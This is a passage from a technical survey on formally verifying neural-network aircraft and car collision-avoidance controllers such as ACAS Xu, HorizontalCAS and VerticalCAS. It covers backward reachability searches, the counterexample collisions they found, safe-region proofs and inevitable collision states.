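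Bak and Tran also divide the speeds into bands of 100 feet per second and the ownship's heading into steps of 1.5 degrees. They treat two kinds of vertical motion separately: either the aircraft stay at the same height throughout, or the time until they lose vertical separation counts down second by second. The number of unsafe cases is then

Four positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion give 1,267,200 combinations.

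For each case, the program works as follows:

1. Take the set S of unsafe states and the advisory a that the ownship was following when it got there. Compute P, the set of all states one second earlier from which a leads into S.
2. The choice of network depends on the advisory before a, so consider each of the five possible earlier advisories b in turn.
3. List the grid cells that P touches. Run the network for b on the rounded state of each cell, and keep the cell if the network returns a.
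4. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, stop and report an unsafe path.
5. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the kept parts of P in place of S and b in place of a. If no cells are left, abandon this branch.

In the final state of one published collision, the aircraft are 253.5 feet apart and the ownship is in a strong right turn. One second earlier, they were 1,299.3 feet apart and the ownship was in a weak right turn. This path is possible only if the network for "weak right" returns "strong right" in the earlier state, which it does. One more step back, the distance is 2,359.3 feet. After 61 steps, the search reaches a valid starting state, with the aircraft 61,462 feet apart.

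Step 1 needs no approximation of the aircraft's motion. While the ownship turns at a constant rate c, its position (x, y) and velocity (u, w) obey

x′ = u, y′ = w, u′ = −cw, w′ = cu.

These equations are linear, so multiplying the state by a fixed matrix gives the state one second later, and multiplying by the inverse matrix gives the state one second earlier. A set with flat faces keeps flat faces under this calculation, and the errors that build up in a forward analysis do not arise. The sets are still slightly too large because flat faces must enclose a curved range of velocities. Step 3 only runs the networks, so it works for a network of any size or type.

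### What the two theorems cover

By Bak and Tran's soundness theorem, the rounded system is safe if the program finds no unsafe path in any case. To see why, suppose the rounded system could reach a collision. The final state of that path would belong to one of the cases. The state before it would belong to P, in a cell where the network returns the required advisory, so step 3 would keep that cell. The same argument applies to every earlier state back to the start, where step 4 would have reported the path.

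The proof applies to an aircraft only if its software includes the rounding, so it does not cover the original networks. Near a boundary between two advisories, a network may return one for the exact state and the other for the rounded state, and the two flights then diverge. Bak and Tran suggest that adding the rounding could be attractive for certification, since it usually makes a controller only slightly worse and makes it much easier to analyse.

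The theorem also covers distances only at whole seconds. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide unsafe area in less than half a second. If a collision occurs between two checks, a slightly different starting state would usually produce one at a check, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

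When the program finds an unsafe path, it picks a point near the middle of the path's starting states and simulates the flight from there with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft come too close, the counterexample is real. Otherwise it is spurious, and the program halves one of the grid sizes and tries again. By the completeness theorem, this process ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

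The proof of completeness begins with a small ball of initial states that all lead to a collision through the same advisories. Each second of flight is invertible, so the ball maps to a region of positive volume among the unsafe states. Once the grid is fine enough, one of the cases fits inside that region, and tracing it back leads into the ball. If only isolated initial states lead to a collision, the theorem relies on there being finitely many 32-bit numbers, which is little help in practice.

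The method can therefore prove that the original system is unsafe in the model, but never that it is safe.

### Four collisions with the original networks

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for the networks' whole operating range. Their program usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The original networks also failed from the same starting states. When Bak and Tran searched the cases in a different order, they found different collisions.

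The table lists the four encounters for which Bak and Tran publish every step. The last column, calculated from the published starting states, shows how far apart the aircraft would have been if the ownship had flown straight on.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Distance in the unsafe state | Distance without any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 ft | about 4,260 ft |
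| Fast ownship, different heights | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 ft | about 56,000 ft |
| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 | 1,113 | 309 ft | about 490 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 471 ft | about 75 ft |

In the first two encounters, the system causes the near collision. In the tail chase, the intruder comes from behind and would have passed well to the right of the ownship. When the intruder is still 54,540 feet away, the network starts advising right turns. It continues for 54 seconds, until the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees and into the intruder's path.

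Bak and Tran find this case particularly worrying because engineers usually evaluate such systems by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

In the second encounter, the aircraft start at different heights and lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. On straight courses they would have passed each other after 39 seconds, while still vertically separated. But the system keeps the ownship turning right for 70 seconds, which brings it onto nearly the same course as the intruder, and the two are still close together when they reach the same height. The final distance is only 1.5 feet below the limit. Bak and Tran think the ownship could have avoided the near collision if the system had stopped advising a right turn in the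 last few seconds.

In the other two encounters, the aircraft would have come too close even without the system, and the system fails to prevent it. At the edge of the range, the network advises a turn as soon as it can respond to the intruder, but the slow ownship can't get clear in time and ends up closer to the intruder than if it had flown straight. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably require retraining. They also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" normally leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre.

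The slow intruder starts on a direct collision course. The ownship turns left for 86 seconds, until the intruder is almost straight behind it and on nearly the same heading. The network receives the direction to the intruder as an angle, and *UR4NNV* (2024) specifies a range of −π to π (−180 to 180 degrees) for both angle inputs. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, its direction changes by only 1.3 degrees, but the input jumps from −179.3 to +179.4 degrees. At that moment the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 feet apart. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the near collision.

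Three of the four encounters are unusual because the intruder flies at roughly the speed of sound or faster. The fourth is more ordinary, with the intruder flying at about 230 knots and the ownship at about 66. In Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, Bak describes the findings as "edge cases where surprisingly the system did not work as intended".

### Speeds at which the rounded system is safe

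Many of the unsafe encounters combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using squares of 250 feet and speed bands of 50 feet per second. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no unsafe path. In the model, the rounded system is therefore safe at these speeds against any intruder that flies in a straight line at up to 1,200 feet per second. The original networks have not been proved safe at these speeds, but no collision is known.

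For ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was safe in level flight but not when the aircraft started at different heights. Refining the grid eventually led to the discovery of the collision at 964.1 feet per second with the original networks. Limiting the intruder's speed instead did not lead to a proof, because the program still found collisions, such as the one at 390 feet per second.

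Fixing both speeds makes the problem far easier. With the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the program proved all 38,400 cases safe in about a minute. An earlier analysis of the simpler HorizontalCAS networks at the same two speeds took 227 processor-hours.

### How often simulation finds the collisions

Simulation can also find such collisions, but rarely. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions, and repeated this 100 times for each kind of vertical motion. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch produced 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so most batches found none. These collisions are rarer because the random starting state must have the right timing as well as the right geometry.

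In the level collisions, the ownship averaged 133.4 feet per second and the intruder averaged 997.8. The paper's text describes the intruder as slow and the ownship as fast, which contradicts these figures.

The backward search found collisions at far more extreme speeds than the simulations did. In level flight, the fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452.3 feet per second, while the search found a collision with the ownship at 881.6. With different starting heights, the two figures are 343.0 and 964.1. The figures for the intruder are less reliable. For the simulated level collisions, Bak and Tran report a lowest intruder speed of 927.6 and a standard deviation of 147.5, but speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 that average 997.8 can't have a standard deviation above about 119.

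Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated the same networks under a wider range of conditions, with a million encounters per test. When they varied all the starting values and the intruder flew straight, 8 in a million encounters ended in a collision, close to the 11 in a million that Bak and Tran's average implies. When the intruder turned at a constant rate, between 410 and 600 in a million did, at least 50 times as many. Assuming that the intruder flies straight therefore makes the system look much safer than it would be against one that turns. Sheikhi and Bak concluded that verifying the whole operating range was probably beyond existing tools, even for an intruder that flies straight.

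These rates don't predict how often collisions would happen in service, because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. The developers' simulations, which used realistic encounters and included sensor errors, produced a near mid-air collision in about one encounter in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that one can't tell from that figure whether the sensor errors or the advisories caused the near collisions. The collisions they found happen with perfect sensing, so the system itself must be at fault.

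### Proofs under narrower conditions

Two earlier analyses found no collisions, but they covered far fewer encounters. Clavière and colleagues studied the original ACAS Xu networks in level flight, with the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. Each encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet and lasts at most 20 seconds. They divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes and computed the reachable set forwards from each one. If the proof failed for a box, they cut it into eight and tried again, up to twice.

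After 12 days of computation, Clavière and colleagues had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe, and the other 9.7 per cent remained unproved. The proof succeeded for about 75 per cent of the starting states when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and for 85 to 100 per cent when it approached from other directions. They suggest that these diagonal approaches are more critical for the controller than an intruder straight ahead, though the diagonal approaches may just be harder to analyse.

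Their result is stronger than Bak and Tran's in that it covers every moment, not just whole seconds, and applies to the original networks without rounding. It also allows the controller up to a second to compute each advisory. The two results do not contradict each other, because none of the four published collisions has an ownship at 700 feet per second and an intruder at 600.

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues analysed 50 smaller networks for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They fixed the ownship's speed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142. Their program divides the states into cells, finds every advisory the network could give in each cell, and follows all of them forwards. With 6.86 million cells, the result was inconclusive. With 34.6 million, the program proved that the aircraft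 are always at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation.

That proof assumes exact turn rates. When Irfan and colleagues allowed both aircraft's turn rates to vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it fell to 475 feet, which no longer proves the system safe. If the aircraft start at the same height, the proof still holds with a variation of 0.5 degrees per second. The model uses 3.5 degrees per second for strong turns, but the advisory calls for 3, so the proofs with small variations do not cover an ownship that turns at exactly the advised rate.

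These networks receive the intruder's position as two distances, forwards and sideways, instead of a distance and an angle. Irfan and colleagues chose this form to make the analysis more precise, but it also removes the jump in angle behind the ownship that preceded the slow-intruder collision.

They also tested single decisions by checking whether each network gives the same advisory throughout regions where the lookup table does. In the sampled regions, the median network did so over 99.66 per cent of the volume, but one network did so over only 67 per cent. The closed loop was still safe at the two fixed speeds, so a faulty decision does not necessarily lead to a collision, because later advisories can correct it.

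A network that has been flight tested can still make unsafe choices. In a controlled experiment, two light aircraft flew with a network trained by reinforcement learning to stay at least 2,000 metres from an intruder and then return to course. The verifier Marabou later searched for states exactly 2,000 metres from the intruder where a turn could stop the distance from shrinking but the network did not choose one. It found such states for every intruder direction analysed. The network also broke the expected rule in five of six typical situations, such as a head-on approach or an intruder overtaking from behind.

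These violations concern a margin 13 times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. The analysis did not determine whether a flight would ever reach the states where they occur. The training simulation rarely produced these states, which probably explains why the network handles them badly. Working backwards from them, as Bak and Tran do from near collisions, could show whether an ordinary encounter leads to them.

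### What follows for retrained networks

All the ACAS Xu collisions above involve the original networks. A literature search found no closed-loop test of networks retrained with ART, so any conclusion about their closed-loop behavior is an inference.

ART's proof does not rule out encounters like the four published collisions, because none of their states lies in the region of any of the ten properties. In all four, the ownship is too slow for properties 1 to 4. Properties 5 and 6 apply only when the aircraft are at equal height, the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the headings are almost exactly opposite. These conditions never occur together in the four encounters. Properties 7 to 10 concern aircraft at different heights, so only the fast-ownship encounter could involve them, and it never enters their regions. A retrained network could therefore satisfy all ten properties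 and still give the same advisories in all four encounters.

Retraining might nevertheless remove these collisions by accident. ART changed about 4 per cent of the advisories in Lin and colleagues' tests. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports a larger accuracy loss from ART, nearly six percentage points, even on networks that were already safe. The four encounters last about 60 to 160 decisions each, so a 4 per cent rate would alter two to six decisions per encounter if the changes were spread evenly. Those changes could prevent a collision or cause a new one, so neither the counterexamples nor the closed-loop proofs for the original networks carry over to the retrained ones.

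The usual tests of retrained networks cannot detect the difference, because they measure how many properties a network satisfies and how closely it agrees with the original. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* excludes only the known counterexamples to property 2 from the comparison with the original. A repair that changed the network's outputs only on those counterexamples would score perfectly and keep all four collisions.

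To remove such collisions deliberately, a training method needs requirements derived from the closed loop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) takes this approach with ReachECO, a program that follows a controller's behaviour over many steps to work out how the controller's outputs must change.

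## Proving safety against a model of aircraft motion

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe input–output properties like those for ACAS Xu as sanity checks. They instead used the equations of motion to follow every possible encounter forwards and see whether it could end in a near mid-air collision. Other researchers have used the equations to work out in advance which advisories are safe in which states, so that they can check single decisions instead of whole encounters.

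### Following every encounter forwards

Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. HorizontalCAS, the open-source system that Muraro later retrained, recommends turns, and VerticalCAS recommends changes in vertical speed. VerticalCAS has nine advisories: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and strengthened climbs and descents at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. As in ACAS Xu, neural networks replace an optimised table. The networks give the same advisory as the table 97.9 per cent of the time in HorizontalCAS and 94.9 per cent in VerticalCAS.

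The analysis divides the states of an encounter into cells and works as follows:

1. For each cell, use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that a network could give somewhere in the cell.
2. Mark all cells in which an encounter can begin as reachable.
3. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later. Mark every cell that this region overlaps.
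4. Also mark the cells at the edge of the sensing range, because a new intruder can appear there at any time.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a marked cell contains a near mid-air collision or the reachable set stops changing.

Step 3 is easy to follow in VerticalCAS. Let h be the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and a its vertical acceleration. If the intruder flies level, then one second later

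new h = h − v − a/2,
new v = v + a.

In one example cell, h is between 200 and 210 feet and v is between 0 and 2 feet per second. If the advisory makes the ownship accelerate downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, the new h is between 204.1 and 216.1 feet and the new v is between −12.2 and −10.2 feet per second. The analysis marks the whole of every cell that overlaps these ranges as reachable, including the parts that the aircraft cannot reach, so a collision in the reachable set may be spurious.

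In VerticalCAS, τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, whereas in HorizontalCAS and ACAS Xu it is the time until they lose vertical separation.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions to the verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the verifier | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Intruder | Flies level | Flies straight at 185 ft/s |
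| Ownship | Accelerates at one exact rate for each advisory, or by up to 3 ft/s² either way when clear of conflict | Flies at 200 ft/s and turns at one exact rate for each advisory |
| Proved separation | 390 ft vertically at τ = 0 | 1,046 ft horizontally |
| Reachable set stops changing | 29 seconds after τ = 0 | 115 seconds after τ = 0 |

In VerticalCAS, a near mid-air collision means the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Both systems are safe in the model by this definition. The proofs cover unlimited time because once a step adds no new states, later steps cannot add any.

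Both analyses check the separation only once per second, but their margins are large enough to allow for this. The HorizontalCAS aircraft can close by at most 385 feet in a second, so they stay more than 850 feet apart between checks.

The turn rates are a more serious restriction. The HorizontalCAS proof assumes strong turns of exactly 3.5 degrees per second, but the model that produced the table allows 2 to 4, with an average of 3. An ownship that makes a strong turn at 3 degrees per second is outside the proof, as in the later ACAS sXu analysis.

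The ownship must also be faster than the intruder. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed, errors in the reachable set put the intruder closer than it could really get, and the proof failed. They add that the method cannot prove safety against an intruder with as much control as the ownship, since such an intruder could chase the ownship into a collision.

The same calculation shows how late the system can start to react. HorizontalCAS senses intruders up to 50,000 feet away. Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety for encounters that begin anywhere outside a circle that reaches 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship and 2,000 feet behind it. The proof failed when the circle reached only 10,000 feet ahead. In the model, the networks' decisions therefore matter for safety only in a small part of the sensing range.

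### Looser bounds on the aircraft's motion

Julian and Kochenderfer recomputed the separation with the VerticalCAS accelerations varying around their assumed values, because pilots do not accelerate at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared.

| Variation either way (ft/s²) | Separation at τ = 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Proved safe |
| 1 | 375 ft | Proved safe |
| 2 | 215 ft | Proved safe |
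| 3 | 200 ft | Proved safe |
| 4 | 113 ft | Proved safe |
| 5 | 101 ft | Proved safe |
| 6 | 12 ft | Unproved |

The last successful proof has a margin of one foot. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute covers 25 feet in a second, so with that much variation the aircraft might briefly come too close between two checks.

Late pilot reactions cause a different problem. When the model allowed the pilot to still be following any advisory from the last three seconds, the reachable set included many collisions. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent. The pilot, still following an earlier advisory, climbs past the intruder, and the network now advises a climb. By the time the pilot responds to the descent advisory, it is out of date, and the advice can keep reversing until the aircraft collide.

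Julian and Kochenderfer solved this without retraining. They added an online cost, a penalty that the system applies to an advisory's score during flight. Their penalty stops the system from reversing more than once in an encounter. With it, they proved VerticalCAS safe with a three-second delay, though again only for exact accelerations.

HorizontalCAS was less robust, and even a slight variation in the turn rates made a collision reachable. Smaller cells might have restored the proof, but Julian and Kochenderfer changed the networks instead. They lowered the penalty for alerting in the optimisation that produces the table, which enlarged the regions where the table advises a turn, and trained new networks on the new table. These networks were provably safe even when both aircraft's turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second, but they alert more often.

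Unlike ART, this approach changed the training data instead of the loss, and the proof came from a separate calculation afterwards. Changing the data worked because it gave the aircraft more room.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

Safe regions depend only on the equations of motion, so unlike a reachable set, they remain valid when the networks change. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived such regions and compared them with the real ACAS X decision table. They worked with the system's development team on run 13, a version for airliners that gives only vertical advisories.

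The model assumes perfect sensing and an intruder with a constant velocity. The ownship also flies straight when seen from above, but its vertical speed can change. After an advisory, the pilot may take a few seconds to react, then accelerates at at least a quarter of gravity (g/4) until the aircraft complies.

Consider an advisory to climb at a rate u or more, and a pilot who reacts at once. Let v be the current climb rate and a the minimum acceleration. The lowest path that complies with the advisory has, after t seconds, the height

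vt + at²/2 while the aircraft accelerates,
ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

An ownship in level flight with an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute has v = 0, u = 25 and a = 8, in feet and seconds. After 20 seconds it is at least 461 feet higher. An intruder that flies level and comes within 500 feet horizontally at that moment is safe if it is less than 361 feet above the ownship's starting height, because the ownship will pass more than 100 feet above it. Applying the same reasoning along the whole path gives the advisory's safe region. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no near mid-air collision can occur in the model if the encounter starts in a safe region and each new advisory is safe when the system issues it.

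They also rewrote the regions as explicit formulas, so that testing an advisory takes little arithmetic. This let them test all 648 billion entries of the table. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 97.7 per cent of the entries either passed or had no alternative that would pass. In the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion entries, the table's advisory failed but another would have passed.

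In one of these conflicts, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship climbs at the same rate. If both hold these rates, the ownship climbs above the intruder before they pass, and they are then about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is not to climb, so the ownship levels off while the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they pass within 67 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then set out to improve.

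Most conflicts are less serious, because the condition requires an advisory to remain safe even if the pilot follows it forever. But ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second, and it often starts with a mild one to avoid disturbing the pilot. The full system was also tested on many of the conflicts, and it resolved many of those with later advisories.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe for the next few seconds and a later advisory can still prevent a collision after that. They tested both conditions under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, and found 14.8 to 15.5 billion conflicts with the original condition and 32 million to 899 million with the safeable one.

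ACAS X could not correct some of these remaining conflicts later. In one, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and closing slowly, at 90 feet per second. The intruder is 300 feet above the ownship and descending faster. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent. If the pilot needs five seconds to respond and can follow a new advisory only after seven seconds, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent available at that point avoids the intruder. An initial advisory to climb would have avoided it.

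Even a safeable conflict does not prove that a collision will follow. The condition tests whether one follow-up advisory, fixed in advance, works however the pilot flies before it is issued, whereas ACAS X chooses the follow-up later, when it has more information. Jeannin and colleagues also checked only the entries of the table, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, so they describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification.

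### Checking networks against the safe regions

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues used Reluplex to check an early set of VerticalCAS networks against such regions. For each advisory, they searched for states where the network gives that advisory even though it is not safeable and another advisory is.

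Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, but the edges of the safe regions include parabolas. Julian and colleagues replaced the curves with straight segments, always placed so that they enlarged the region to be searched. They also grouped the ownship's climb rates into ranges 2 feet per second wide and cut the regions into thin slices. The networks do not receive the horizontal closing speed, so the analysis assumes the worst case, in which aircraft that have lost horizontal separation may never regain it.

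The 42,032 searches took 11 hours. Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of them, or 9.4 per cent. In 2,605 of these, about two thirds, the unsafe advisory was "clear of conflict". Some of these cases are plainly dangerous, because the network gives no warning when a collision is only seconds away.

Many other counterexamples occur because the requirement is too strict. In some states, the region where a climb is unsafe touches the region where a descent is unsafe at a single point, and no other advisory is safeable nearby. To meet the requirement, the network would have to switch between climbing and descending at exactly that point, which an approximation of a table will almost never do. The straight segments did not cause the counterexamples, since one network produced 1,476 every time Julian and colleagues varied the segments' length and the side of the curve they lay on.

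The figure of 3,957 counts the slices that contain at least one bad input. It does not measure how many encounters would end in a collision or how often aircraft would enter those states.

### One check for unlimited time

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) generalizes the idea behind the safe regions into a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. A person first proves that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe, using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The proof uses an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves while it obeys the envelope.

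Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain this with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay positive, and at least every T seconds the controller chooses a new velocity v, which takes effect at once. The envelope permits v if

p + Tv > 0,

because the car then remains at a positive position until the next decision. The invariant is p > 0. A network F that chooses the velocity is therefore safe if

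for every p > 0, p + T·F(p) > 0.

With T = 1, the network F(p) = −p/2 passes because p − p/2 is positive, but F(p) = −2p fails because it would take the car from 3 to −3 in one second.

In general, for every state in the invariant, the network must choose an action that the envelope permits. Each permitted action keeps the system in the invariant until the next decision, so a system that starts there stays there indefinitely. Checking individual decisions therefore covers unlimited time, and there is no need to compute trajectories for each new network.

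This condition is an input–output property, but unlike the ACAS Xu properties, it is linked to the equations of motion by the proof of the envelope. Training on whole regions could in principle enforce a condition from VerSAILLE, but ART as published handles only boxes of inputs and linear conditions on the outputs. In VerSAILLE's conditions, the permitted outputs depend on the input, often through squares and products. Teuber and colleagues check networks after training and do not address training methods.

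### Handling curved conditions exactly

Standard network verifiers share the restriction to linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, which uses such a verifier for curved ones:

1. Enclose each curve between straight segments.
2. Divide the inputs into pieces, each with its own set of linear conditions, and give each piece to the verifier.
3. When the verifier finds a counterexample, extend it to the surrounding region in which every ReLU stays on or stays off. The network is a single linear function there.
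4. Put this linear function into the original curved conditions and let an exact solver decide whether the region contains a real violation. If not, discard it as spurious.

Step 2 greatly reduces the number of questions. For one VerticalCAS network, the conditions could combine in up to 39 trillion ways, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 questions. Step 4 makes the method complete as well as sound for ReLU networks. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons.

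Those were VerticalCAS networks, the same size as those in the Reluplex study. Teuber and colleagues used as the envelope the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for a pilot who reacts immediately. They considered every state with a level intruder up to 8,000 feet above or below, an ownship climbing or descending at up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the loss of horizontal separation. They ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. The previous advisory determines which network is used, and the table gives the result for each network.

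| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | – | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Proved | – | 0.28 hours |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 49,428 | 5.45 hours |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 34,658 | 5.18 hours |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 5,360 | 4.05 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 11,323 | 4.89 hours |
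| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Violated | 5,259 | 3.66 hours |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Violated | 7,846 | 4.45 hours |

In one of the violations, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a strengthened descent at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and six seconds later the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision that another advisory would have avoided. A late reversal is dangerous because an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute needs 4.7 seconds to reach the advised descent rate if it accelerates at g/3. After six seconds it is only about 33 feet below its starting height, whereas a steady climb would have taken it 150 feet above.

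The two proofs do not guarantee that a whole encounter is safe. The network for "do not climb" can advise a descent at 1,500 feet per minute. The next decision then comes from the network for that descent advisory, and that network violates the condition. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders also found counterexamples for both proved networks. A violation means that an advisory would allow a collision if it stayed in force, but a later advisory could still prevent some of these collisions, as with the ACAS X table.

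These violations need not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe, because the two analyses differ. The earlier proof covered smaller networks, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. It also followed encounters from their beginning, so it did not cover states that good earlier advice prevents. Mosaic checks every state from which an advisory could still keep the aircraft apart, however the aircraft got there. The envelope also allows the pilot any acceleration above a minimum, while the main proof for VerticalCAS assumes an exact value.

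### Why larger reachable sets were not enough

A program that computes reachable sets can prove safety for unlimited time if its sets stop growing at a safe distance from any collision, as they did for HorizontalCAS. Such programs have more difficulty proving VerSAILLE's guarantee, which covers the whole invariant. Teuber and colleagues compared Mosaic with four reachable-set programs on a cruise-control network. Of these, only NNV proved any safety result. It showed that the car was safe for a tenth of a second when starting from 0.009 per cent of the states.

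They then used NNV to test whether the car could leave the invariant. The invariant has a curved edge, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but NNV needs starting sets with straight sides. If such a set extends beyond the curve, it includes states from which even full braking fails, so the proof fails for every network. If the set stays inside the curve, it omits the states closest to the edge, where a wrong decision is most likely to cause a crash.

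Teuber and colleagues tried the second option. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" a network for which they already had concrete examples of collisions. NNV's analysis was sound for the states it was given, but those states did not include the dangerous ones.

The VerticalCAS result for "do not climb" shows the same problem on a smaller scale. With straight segments alone, Mosaic found only spurious counterexamples and could not complete the proof. The exact solver in step 4 removed these counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the linearised regions from the Reluplex study could not have been used to prove this network safe either.

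### Later work

*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) combines the two approaches. It computes reachable sets over a limited time, uses them to find an invariant, and proves the resulting control envelope in differential dynamic logic. VerSAILLE needs an envelope and invariant that someone has found by hand or in earlier work, so this could reduce its main manual effort. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE's kind of guarantee to networks that compute with finite precision.

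Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a car that must not hit another car in the same lane of a motorway. They proved an envelope safe for trips of any length, even if the car's reaction time and braking force vary within known limits. A network that chooses whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate was then supposed to stay within this envelope.

Before they could check a network, they found that the benchmark's simulator did not match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and the car then adjusted its speed to the new target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore accelerate to 15 when told to "brake". Proofs about the specified car could not apply to networks trained in this simulator.

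Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network in a version of the simulator where "brake" acts directly on the car. Their check took 3.6 hours and found 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the default environment. In one, the network did not brake even though braking would have prevented the crash.

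## Situations in which no action prevents a collision

In Prebet and colleagues' example, the network did not brake, although braking would have prevented the crash. With a shorter gap or a higher speed, braking would not have prevented it. The losing set consists of the states from which a collision follows whatever the controller does.

The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced the same idea under that name. Whether a state is lost depends on how both the robot and the obstacles can move. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, two metres from a wall. A harder case is a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with winding corridors. It may be lost as soon as it enters, long before it touches a wall. If so, any aeroplane outside that can no longer avoid entering is also lost. A vehicle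 is outside the losing set if it has at least one collision-free path that continues forever. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) therefore defines inevitable collisions over paths of unlimited length.

For a controller that decides at regular intervals, every state is of one of three kinds:

- lost: a collision follows whatever the controller does;
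- critical: some actions keep the collision avoidable, and others make it inevitable;
- free: whatever the controller does now, it can still avoid a collision at its next decision.

A vehicle in a free state can become lost only by entering a critical state and taking a wrong action there. A controller that chooses correctly in every critical state therefore avoids every collision that was avoidable at the start.

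### A car closing on a slower one

The cruise-control model that Teuber and colleagues use is simple enough to work out by hand. The front car drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which the rear car is closing it, and B the rear car's maximum braking. Under full braking, the closing speed falls steadily to zero in v/B seconds. Its average over that time is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2B). The rear car can avoid a collision only if

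p > v²/(2B).

Full braking works best, because any weaker braking leaves the closing speed higher at every later moment. With a closing speed of v = 20 m/s and a full braking deceleration of B = 8 m/s², the boundary of the losing set is at 25 metres. Doubling the closing speed moves the boundary to 100 metres.

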